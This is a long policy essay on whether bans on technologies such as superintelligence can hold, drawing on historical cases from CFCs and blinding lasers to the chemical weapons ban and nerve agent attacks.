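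Sandberg found no ban in history that was watertight, but most did not need to be, because partial compliance can still reduce a harm that builds up gradually. Merkle's argument that a ban must be watertight holds only where one violator can cause the whole harm. He had self-replicating machines in mind, and people who expect superintelligence to escape human control think it belongs in the same class.

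A violator must also be able to build the banned technology. Merkle's 0.01 per cent is a share of people, and almost nobody in a random 0.01 per cent of humanity could train a frontier AI model. Whether a ban holds depends on how many actors are capable of breaking it and how likely each is to cheat.

Suppose ten states or companies could build the forbidden system, and each has a 1 per cent chance of violating the ban in any year, independently of the others. For the ban to hold for 20 years, all ten must obey it every year, which makes 200 chances for a violation. The probability that none occurs is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With only three capable actors, it is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent.

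| Capable actors | Yearly chance that each violates | Chance of no violation in 20 years | Average wait for the first violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 13% | about 10 years |
| 3 | 1% | 55% | about 34 years |
| 10 | 0.5% | 37% | about 20 years |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% | about 100 years |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. In the first row, each actor is very trustworthy by ordinary standards, yet the ban probably fails within 20 years, which is why Merkle's worry is serious. But a ban that is far from perfect can still be likely to last for decades if few actors can break it or each has little reason to.

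The calculation ignores the chance that a violation may fail. If inspectors stop half of all attempts before anyone finishes the system, the first row in effect becomes the third. The actors are also unlikely to be independent. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too, so violations would tend to cluster. If each actor's yearly risk of violating the ban stays the same, clustering makes a long period without violations more likely, but it also means that one violation may end the whole ban.

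The most worrying omission is that the number of capable actors can grow. If better algorithms and cheaper chips raised it from ten to a hundred, each with the same 1 per cent annual risk, the chance of a year without a violation would be only about 37 per cent. A lasting ban therefore requires keeping the necessary equipment scarce. *The great threat from artificial intelligence*, a column in TechCentral.ie, notes that only a handful of companies make advanced chips and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes a crucial machine for producing the most advanced ones, but adds that competitors could one day overtake ASML.

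The other reply to Merkle is that a ban can give people useful time even if it is eventually evaded. Sandberg favours speeding up technologies that reduce a risk relative to those that increase it, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development. Even a temporary ban is enough if a defence arrives before the danger does. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, takes a similar view of the American bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but says that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend).

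Merkle could answer that the delay changes who builds the technology first. Suppose careful companies would build a superintelligence in five years, and a reckless group, working in secret and without the companies' published results, would need twelve. A ban that only the careful companies obey would delay superintelligence by seven years, but the reckless group would then build it first. The ban would be worth having if everyone else used those seven years to find a way to detect or contain the system, but if they did nothing, it would only have shifted the work to a more reckless group.

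### Kelly's survey of prohibitions

To see whether bans on technology work, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, looked for every large-scale ban in the past 1,000 years. *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay on his blog The Technium, lists about 40 official bans by a nation, a culture or a religious group. It leaves out bans by individuals and small localities.

A few bans lasted a century or more. By Kelly's account, Japan under the shoguns outlawed guns for 100 years, Italy banned silk reeling for 200 years, and Ming China banned ships for exploration for 300 years. But technology changed slowly then, and Kelly thought that bans lasted little longer than the technology would have taken to become obsolete anyway. He plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and found that later bans were shorter. He concluded that "prohibitions are in effect postponements",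 because a technology banned in one place thrives in another and eventually returns.

His chart is seriously flawed because it includes only bans that have ended. This makes bans look shorter-lived than they are, since some of the longest-lasting modern bans are still in force. The convention on weather modification, for instance, is nearly 50 years old.

Averaging only the bans that have ended can greatly underestimate how long bans last. Suppose that, of ten bans, five ended after 20 years each and five are still in force after 50 years. The ended bans lasted an average of 20 years, but that figure leaves out the 50 years in which each of the other bans could have ended and did not. Counting those years, the ten bans have lasted (5 × 20) + (5 × 50) = 350 years in total, with five endings. If the risk of ending is the same every year, the best estimate of how long a ban lasts is therefore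 350/5 = 70 years, more than three times the average for the ended bans.

The risk of a ban failing may not be constant over time. A ban might become less likely to fail as people grow used to it, which would make the 70-year estimate too low, or more likely to fail as the technology gets cheaper, which would make the estimate too high. Either way, 20 years is too low for these ten bans, since half have already lasted 50.

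The same flaw affects Kelly's claim that bans are getting shorter. A ban that began ten years before he drew the chart could appear on it only if it had lasted less than ten years, while a ban from 1400 could appear with a length of several centuries. Recent bans would therefore look short even if nothing about bans had changed. The trend may also be real, but the chart cannot establish it.

Some of the historical cases are also doubtful. Sandberg says the content, length and effect of the Chinese sea bans are debatable. The bans were meant to suppress piracy and rebellion, and their purpose and severity varied between dynasties. Removing them from Kelly's list would not help his critics much, though, because they were among the longest bans on it.

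Kelly has a stronger argument when he says that a local ban leaves the technology free to develop elsewhere. An extreme example is the ordinance against superintelligence that the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed in November 2026. Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote it, admits that it is not currently enforceable and says that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day would make no difference, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). He hopes that hundreds of cities will copy it and so push state and federal lawmakers to act. Kelly's survey would exclude a ban this small, but many national bans have the same weakness. That weakness is a good reason to want an international ban. It is also a reason to be careful about using Kelly's survey, which covers largely national and cultural bans, to predict how an international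 one would fare.

A ban that only delays a technology can still succeed. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it, but lifted the ban from 1917 to 1923 because of dairy shortages around the First World War. For most of that time the ban spared dairy farmers a legal competitor, though Kelly could call it futile because it ended and people bought margarine. And a ban that lasts until the technology is obsolete, as Kelly suggests many do, has lasted as long as anyone needed it. Kelly objects to people who want to eliminate a technology for good, but he notes that the Amish find delay useful enough.

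### The argument that AI is inevitable

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, published the best-known recent defence of Kelly's conclusion, *The future of AI is already written*, in 2025. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley and argues that banning some technologies and promoting others will "only delay the inevitable". In its view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Mechanize raises the objections that governments stopped human cloning and that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but still maintains that people have far less control than they think.

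Bostrom has a more careful version, which Sandberg calls the technology completion conjecture. It holds that, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. No ban can disprove this, because any ban still in force might end tomorrow. The conjecture also gives no dates, so even if it is true, we learn little from it about how long a ban could delay a technology. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and the workshops of his time could probably have made the parts. Nobody banned the machine, but engineers finished most of it only in 1991, more than 160 years later.

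Mechanize's claim about the order of inventions matters more, because if the order is fixed, nobody can use a delay to get defences ready first. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago (2025), co-founder of Workshop Labs, argues that differential development is achievable and that Mechanize's determinism is an excuse for joining in. Sandberg also thinks the order is often a matter of chance, since many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have spared the Americas their worst epidemics. This is speculation, as is the claim that the order could not have been different.

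Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, conclude that prominent disputes about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements over how technology changes, rather than disputes about material facts. That seems true of the claim that AI will eventually arrive, but how long a particular restriction has held is a factual question. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of nuclear power in the United States. After 1978, the country built no new plants until 2023, apart from those already under way. Nuclear power was supposed to be the energy source of the future, but regulation held it back for decades in a rich country that knew how to build it, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Americans could get their electricity from coal and gas instead, which made the loss much easier to bear.

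## The case that it depends on the technology

Regulation held back nuclear power in the United States for decades, while much harsher laws have failed to get rid of recreational drugs. Some researchers think contrasts like this make it pointless to ask whether technology bans work in general. They look for the conditions under which a ban holds, so that people can check whether a new technology meets them. People could then reach confident answers that differ from one technology to another.

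Sandberg concludes from his survey of bans that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure (or its use is obvious), when few people want it, and when a single authority decides and enforces. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers.

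A single authority can sometimes restrict a technology that has millions of users. A 2006 American law stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, but did not ban online gambling itself. The government therefore only had to supervise the payment companies. Gamblers could get round the law, but Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans. Many states have since legalised online betting, so the restriction did not last.

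### What makes states want a limit and what makes one feasible

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), who both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, give a fuller account in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They draw on attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the present day. They call a limit successful if it restrains what states do, whether or not it is written into a treaty.

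In their view, a limit can work only if states want it and it is feasible. How much states want it depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", which covers the suffering it causes, whether it kills civilians indiscriminately, and whether it could upset the political order or start an arms race. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but nuclear-armed states keep them because they give a decisive advantage.

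The feasibility of limiting a technology depends on whether states know what the limit forbids, can obey it and can check on one another, and on how many of them have to agree.

Land mines show why clear rules matter. Rules from 1980 let armies keep using mines but required them to protect civilians, for example by fencing off minefields. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines, and states have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million of them. Scharre and Lamberth think complete bans usually work better than rules about when an army may use a weapon, because everyone understands them and they stigmatise the weapon. However, a ban can be less simple than it looks. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small explosives over a wide area, has a definition full of exceptions.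 Australia made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges.

Rules on weapons can fail when states cannot easily obey them, as happened with submarines. Treaties signed between the world wars required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its main protection, and the rule collapsed in wartime.

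Compliance can sometimes be checked without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored some of their nuclear agreements with satellites, and nobody could easily hide the construction of a battleship. The nuclear agreements also needed only two parties, which helped. In 1972 the two countries limited defences against ballistic missiles, and in 1987 they banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Both treaties later broke down, partly because other countries' missiles had become a concern. The United States left the first because it feared missiles from North Korea and Iran. Russia complained that the second did not restrict China, and then violated it.

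Two early attempts to ban weapons fit this account well. Popes forbade the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but the weapon was in widespread use by the end of the 12th century. Japan's shoguns effectively stopped the production of guns in 1607. Scharre and Lamberth say that ban lasted about 250 years, while Kelly says 100. Both weapons were effective and let a commoner kill a trained warrior, which gave rulers a reason to dislike them. But the popes did not command Europe's rival armies, and any ruler who gave up the crossbow risked facing it in battle. The shoguns controlled all of Japan and had little to fear from foreign armies for most of that time.

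Support for a ban can also weaken when conditions change. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth noted that countries near Russia might regret giving up land mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the 1997 treaty banning them. The mines had hardly changed, but the threat of invasion had made them more valuable.

The framework explains outcomes more easily than it predicts them. It gives no weights, so nobody can calculate how horrible a weapon must be for its horror to outweigh a given military value. It is also easy to reason in a circle by inferring how useful a weapon was from whether the ban on it held. To predict whether a ban will hold, someone would have to judge the weapon's value before knowing the outcome.

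That is particularly hard for a new technology. Armies can give it up more easily because they don't yet depend on it, but they may refuse to if it could prove decisive. Scharre and Lamberth recommend defining early bans by a weapon's purpose, since nobody can foresee the technical details. They think a ban on all military AI would be hopelessly vague, as if 19th-century governments had agreed to fight without industrialisation, and that limits on particular military uses have better prospects. A ban on superintelligence is more specific than "no AI", but it is defined by a system's capability rather than its purpose, so it only partly fits their advice.

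### Banning a field and regulating its dangerous uses

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, also thought that whole fields were impossible to ban. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he agreed with Joy that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI might cause a catastrophe, but thought governments would never give them up. He wrote that complete prohibition of nuclear, biological and chemical technologies had "never been politically feasible", because they had too many beneficial uses.

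He wanted governments to create international agencies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes the safe use of nuclear power and investigates countries that may be using it as cover for a weapons programme. The new agencies would monitor the dangerous parts of other fields and could call on sanctions or even military force. He discussed a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church that machines for making DNA should carry electronic locators, be built not to produce dangerous pathogens, and go only to approved laboratories.

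Hughes had two further reasons for keeping the fields open. One was More's argument that people need a technology to defend themselves against it. The other was that some catastrophes are natural. A society that gave up biotechnology to avoid an engineered plague would be less prepared for a natural one.

These are good arguments against banning biology or chemistry, but few people propose that. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned chemical weapons without banning the chemical industry, and advocates of a superintelligence ban hope to leave the rest of AI legal in the same way. Hughes's history is evidence against such a ban only if nobody can separate superintelligence from the rest of the field. Even Kurzweil and Joy agreed on some narrow restrictions. In 2005 they condemned the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they considered a recipe for bioterrorism.

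Regulation may also not be much easier to achieve than a ban. Hughes admitted that states and companies were unwilling to let inspectors into their laboratories, and that strong international agencies might sound as unrealistic as abolishing the technologies. A regulator that must find every dangerous project needs much the same access as an agency enforcing a ban. But countries have more reason to cooperate with regulation, because they keep the benefits of the technologies.

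Hughes expected AI to be the hardest of the three to monitor because he thought the idea of a research "facility" didn't apply to it. The industry now depends on huge data centres, which makes a ban look easier to monitor than it did in 2007, at least while that dependence lasts.

### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Anyone who studies only treaties may underestimate how often people hold a technology back. Matthijs Maas, who did much of this work with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, though he says many need much further analysis.

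Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes some technologies that people abandoned or did not pursue. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they believed, wrongly, that Parliament had outlawed them.

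One objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they were unprofitable or did not work. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it, which hardly counts as restraint. Weak batteries seem a likelier reason for the failure of early electric cars than Maas's suggestion that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine.

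Maas accepts that some projects ended because people thought they would fail, cost too much or duplicate something else. But he thinks hindsight exaggerates how often this happened. Once a government has abandoned a project, people tend to assume it was never viable and that the government would have raced to finish it if it had been. Failed treaties and terrible weapons are also easier to remember than machines that nobody built. In a few cases he finds signs that treaty commitments, public pressure or worries about risk were decisive.

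This is a reasonable warning against dismissing the cases, but it does not make them evidence of restraint. For a case to count, a historian would need to show that somebody wanted the technology, could probably have built it, and stopped because of the danger. We cannot know from a list of candidates how many would meet that test. Many of the cases also concern only one or two countries, so, like Kelly's national bans, they may not have delayed the technology worldwide.

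According to Maas, past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought these features were absent or weaker in AI. AI clearly lacks the first, since companies sell each model while they develop the next.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

The ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is better documented, and it covered products people wanted. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later and gradually tightened it from a partial cut to an almost complete phase-out, which reached developing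 countries in 2010.

The structure of the industry made CFCs easier to ban, according to *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post about successful bans. In the early 1980s, 18 companies made most of the world's CFCs. The American firm DuPont made about a quarter, but CFCs accounted for only 3 per cent of its sales. American companies opposed a ban until 1986, when DuPont had developed substitutes. A ban would then create a market for the substitutes, and the United States began to push for one. European governments resisted until their own companies, such as ICI in Britain, had substitutes too.

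Governments and campaigners had helped bring about the substitutes. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, which gave companies a reason to look for alternatives. Consumers also boycotted products that contained CFCs. In 1992, after chemical companies accused it of criticising without offering solutions, Greenpeace brought engineers together to build a refrigerator without CFCs. They had a prototype within months.

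Some manufacturers would have gone on using CFCs if they could, so the ban did more than confirm a change the industry was already making. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in Nature that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers who used CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

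Scientists were already measuring the air into which the gas escaped, so inspectors could learn that somebody was cheating without entering a factory. Even so, the increase continued for several years before anyone reported it. A few years of cheating did limited harm to the ozone layer, but a warning that late would not stop the single violator that Merkle feared.

### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is closer to a precautionary ban. By the early 1990s, armies seemed close to having lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. Governments banned the weapon before it came into wide use, and the protocol took effect in 1998. Scharre and Lamberth report that no army has fielded such weapons, although many could make them and they would have some military value.

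Governments gave up little by agreeing to the protocol. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and it leaves armies free to use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. A soldier blinded for a few minutes is out of the fight in much the same way as one blinded permanently. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the ban is morally odd, since armies can still shoot people. They attribute much of its success to its narrow scope.

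A ban on a weapon's purpose is easy to agree on but can be hard to verify, because a laser meant to dazzle may do permanent damage at close range. Sandberg thinks dazzlers may partly circumvent the protocol banning blinding lasers. He also notes that armies have shown little interest in these weapons, so it is difficult to know how much the ban changed. It might have worked just as well for a weapon that armies wanted more, but nobody has tested this.

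### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Biologists have paused their own work without a law requiring it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and several American colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that might cause cancer.

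The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued its own guidelines in 1976.

University scientists seem to have obeyed the pause. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, their scientists knew one another, and most needed public grants and wanted to publish. There were no products to withdraw from sale. The pause was also short and led to rules under which most of the work could resume, so a scientist who waited lost little. It did not stop scientists in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme from taking up the same techniques.

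The dangers turned out to be smaller than many people had feared, and the American authorities relaxed the guidelines within a few years. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause their research, but not that the pause prevented a disaster. Scientists studying how bird flu might spread between mammals also paused their research in January 2012, planning to stop for 60 days but waiting a year.

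The AI company employees who signed the 2026 letter on pacing are in a weaker position than Berg's group. Berg and his colleagues could stop their own experiments, but if an AI researcher stops, the company may assign the work to someone else.

### Geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials

AI Impacts looked for technologies that people did not pursue even though they seemed extremely valuable. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there. None involves a worldwide legal ban, but rules or social pressure held people back in all three.

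Geoengineering could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Even a single large country might gain tens of billions of dollars a year. Governments hold back because they do not know whether it is safe, since most climate scientists have opposed the research and campaigners have stopped experiments. The subject was close to taboo for decades. After a prominent scientist broke with this in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold within two years.

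A small group can ignore this kind of pressure. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons full of sulphur dioxide over Mexico, as Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* recounts. A few balloons cannot noticeably cool the earth, so the release did not show that anyone could carry out geoengineering in defiance of governments. Governments would find it harder to contain a technology that worked on a small scale.

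Heninger found that restricting the use of nuclear power also slowed its development. Italy banned it, and AI Impacts estimates that American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Engineers usually learn to build something more cheaply by building more of it, so with fewer plants, nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave countries another reason not to build it. Dangerous AI may not follow this pattern, since a company can improve a model in its own laboratory without releasing it. Attitudes to nuclear power also differed greatly between neighbouring countries, with France continuing to build plants that Italians would not accept.

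In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought forward the covid vaccines by more than a month, but researchers held the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics committees have good reason to be cautious, because people will blame them if a volunteer dies in a trial they allowed, but not if patients die waiting for a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that forgoing these trials for covid led to between 100,000 and a million deaths and trillions of dollars in losses. The summary of the case studies gives only "many thousands of lives", so these figures are very uncertain.

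AI Impacts' main doubt about its own evidence is that the benefits of the technologies it studied were spread widely. A vaccine company that finished a month earlier would have saved many lives without necessarily making much more money. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a plant's owner cannot sell. A technology may be much easier to resist when most of the gains would go to others. AI companies, however, expect to keep a good share of the gains from AI, and AI Impacts gives Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as an example. The group's cases therefore give little reason to think AI companies would hold back.

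### Mirror life

Biologists have recently proposed a ban on mirror bacteria, which, like superintelligence, do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life almost always uses the same one. Its proteins, for example, are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, but nobody has made a whole mirror cell.

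In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems might fail to notice a mirror infection because they recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might be unable to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists proposed what amounts to a moratorium. They asked that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless compelling new evidence shows that the danger is not real. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

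The proposal gained support in 2025. Scientists discussed it at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar and at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The restraint was still voluntary at the end of that year.

Mirror bacteria are in many ways an easy technology to give up. The scientists thought making one was at least ten years away and would take a great deal of money and skill. No company depends on selling them. Mirror molecules may make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror cells, and the proposal would not restrict that work.

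Deciding where the forbidden research begins is harder. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make mirror medicines much more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Scientists disagree about whether to allow such work. AI has the same problem, because research that improves an ordinary model may also bring superintelligence closer. But most of the people who would have to give up mirror life agree that they should, unlike the companies trying to build superintelligence.

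### Which conditions recur

| Case | Value to users | Substitutes | Number of producers | Ease of detection | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs | High, but a small part of DuPont's sales | Good ones from the late 1980s | 18 companies made most of them | Air measurements reveal large emissions, after some delay | Almost complete phase-out, with some illegal production |
| Blinding lasers | Moderate | Dazzlers and ordinary weapons | Many armies could make them | Hard before use | No army has fielded them |
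| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Promising, but no products yet | Experiments outside the pause | Relatively few laboratories | Hard, unless scientists publish | University scientists paused, then resumed under rules |
| Geoengineering | Potentially huge, but spread across the world | Cutting emissions | Large countries could do it | Easy on a large scale | Little research and no large-scale use |
| Nuclear power | High, though much of the benefit goes to the public | Coal, gas and renewable energy | Few, and all need large plants | Very easy | Held back in some countries but not others |
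| Human challenge trials | Very high in a pandemic, but mostly for the public | Ordinary trials | Few drug companies and research centres | Easy | Rare, and too late to speed up the first covid vaccines |
| Mirror life | Low so far | Mirror molecules made by chemists | None yet, and few laboratories could try | Hard in a laboratory | Nobody has made it, but the ban is untested |

In most of these cases, the people who had to stop lost little, because they had a substitute, expected to resume soon, or would have seen most of the benefit go to others. Usually only a few companies, laboratories or governments had to cooperate, and regulators, funders or ethics committees could often stop the work without persuading every user. The cases varied more in how easily violations could be detected. Recombinant-DNA experiments were hard to see from outside, yet scientists stopped, perhaps because few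 had much reason to cheat.

Superintelligence fits the pattern in that few producers could build it. But those producers expect to profit enormously, and people who want superintelligence may not accept today's AI as a substitute.

These cases cannot prove which conditions matter. Even if each of the four conditions in the table could only be high or low, there would be 16 possible combinations, and the table has only seven cases. The conditions also overlap, since a technology with a good substitute is less valuable. Most importantly, nearly all the cases were included because somebody held back. If most failed bans also involved only a few producers, having few producers would not explain why other bans succeeded.

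Scharre and Lamberth's evidence is better because it includes failures. Of the 44 attempts in their summary table, they class six as outright failures and three more as short-lived. But governments choose what to ban, and they are more likely to try when they expect to succeed. The table includes bans on weapons on the moon and on the seabed, where hardly anyone was eager to put them. It also does not show whether complete bans work better than partial ones. Armies may be willing to accept a complete ban only on weapons they can do without, in which case those bans would have held even with worse wording.

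## How far the prohibition of nerve gas has held

Governments have outlawed nerve gas only as part of wider bans on chemical weapons. They agreed to the first modern ban on poison gas in war 37 years before anyone discovered a nerve agent. The record of the nerve gas ban is therefore part of a longer one that includes chlorine, mustard gas and tear gas.

### The bans of 1899 and 1925

At The Hague in 1899, the European powers agreed not to use poison in war. States signed a separate declaration against projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas, according to Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018).

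The declaration failed in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops released 150 tons of chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it into French trenches. The attack arguably did not violate the declaration's wording, because a cylinder is not a projectile. Both sides later fired gas shells, and argued that spreading gas was not a shell's sole object because the shell could also injure people directly. By the end of the war they had used 124,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which caused about a million casualties, including 90,000 deaths.

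The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed this loophole by banning the use of gas in war by any method, but it did not ban making or storing it. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas and to use it against countries that had not joined, so for them the Protocol was little more than a promise not to use gas first against another member. The United States and Japan did not ratify it until the 1970s.

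Italy broke the Protocol ten years after it was signed. Its troops used mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936, and a Soviet estimate puts the casualties from chemical weapons at 15,000. Japan's gas attacks in China killed at least 2,000 people and injured 35,000. Some governments had never accepted that such rules protected everyone. The Hague conference had also banned bullets that expand inside the body, but according to the Hoover Institution, many colonial powers claimed that this ban applied only to wars between European nations.

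### Nerve agents and the Cold War arsenals

Chemists at the German company IG Farben discovered the first nerve agent, tabun, while looking for insecticides. German scientists later discovered sarin and soman, and the Geneva Protocol did not prevent this work. Germany kept nerve agents secret until it surrendered in 1945 and never used them on the battlefield, for reasons historians still debate, although the Nazi regime murdered Jews with other poison gases.

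The victors then built their own nerve gas arsenals. By 1957 the United States had so much sarin that it turned to a new group of nerve agents, from which it chose VX for mass production. Soviet spies obtained the formula for VX. By the mid-1970s Soviet scientists had also developed the Novichok agents, and tests suggested that some were up to eight times as deadly as VX, by the Carnegie Council's account. When the two powers later declared their chemical weapons, Russia reported roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

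The superpowers never used chemical weapons on each other, but some smaller wars involved them. Egypt used phosgene and mustard gas in Yemen between 1963 and 1967. The Carnegie Council says Egypt used nerve gas too, though the evidence for that is weaker.

Rhodesia, a breakaway British colony under white minority rule, poisoned guerrillas in the 1970s with ordinary farm and industrial chemicals. *Long Ignored* (Cross, 2017) reports that the poisonings at times killed more guerrillas than the army did, if the Rhodesian sources are credible. Western diplomats, intelligence services and journalists did not report the poisonings at the time. Other small programmes may also have escaped notice, so any list of violations is probably incomplete.

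### The convention and the destruction of the stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans chemical weapons at every step from development to use, and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check that members comply.

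The convention had 193 members in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The four countries outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel has signed but not ratified it. Egypt refuses to sign, citing Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons.

Eight members admitted to having chemical weapons, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The United States had ten years to destroy its own but took 26, and it destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) announced that this completed the destruction of all 72,304.34 tonnes that members had declared. That total included older weapons such as mustard gas as well as nerve gas.

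This is a remarkable amount of disarmament, well over nine-tenths of it in the United States and Russia. But inspectors could only check what governments declared. When the United States finished destroying its stockpile, treaty members Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria were suspected of having undeclared ones, according to The Malaysian Insight's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023).

### Attacks with nerve agents

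The table lists the main known attacks with nerve agents. Russia and North Korea deny the attacks that other governments blame on them, and Assad's government denied using sarin in Syria.

| Date | Place | Agent | Likely perpetrator | In the convention at the time? | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980s | Iran–Iraq war | Tabun, sarin and other agents | Iraq | No, it did not exist yet | Unknown |
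| March 1988 | Halabja, Iraq | Nerve agents and mustard gas | Iraq | No, it did not exist yet | Up to 5,000 |
| June 1994 | Matsumoto, Japan | Sarin | Aum Shinrikyo | Not a state | 8 |
| March 1995 | Tokyo, Japan | Sarin | Aum Shinrikyo | Not a state | 14 |
| August 2013 | Ghouta, Syria | Sarin | Syria | No | 1,000 to 1,400 |
| February 2017 | Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | VX | North Korea | No | 1 |
| April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun, Syria | Sarin | Syria | Yes | 83 |
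| March 2018 | Salisbury, England | Novichok | Russia | Yes | 1 |
| August 2020 | Siberia, Russia | Novichok family | Russia | Yes | 0 |

Iraq's attacks on Iranian troops are the first well-documented use of nerve agents in battle. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Iran says 60,000 of its soldiers needed treatment for exposure to chemical weapons, but that figure includes mustard gas victims, so nobody knows how many were exposed to nerve agents. Iraqi forces also gassed Halabja, a Kurdish city in Iraq. The United States, which was hostile to Iran, said little about Iraq's chemical attacks, and some American officials suggested that Iran might have gassed Halabja.

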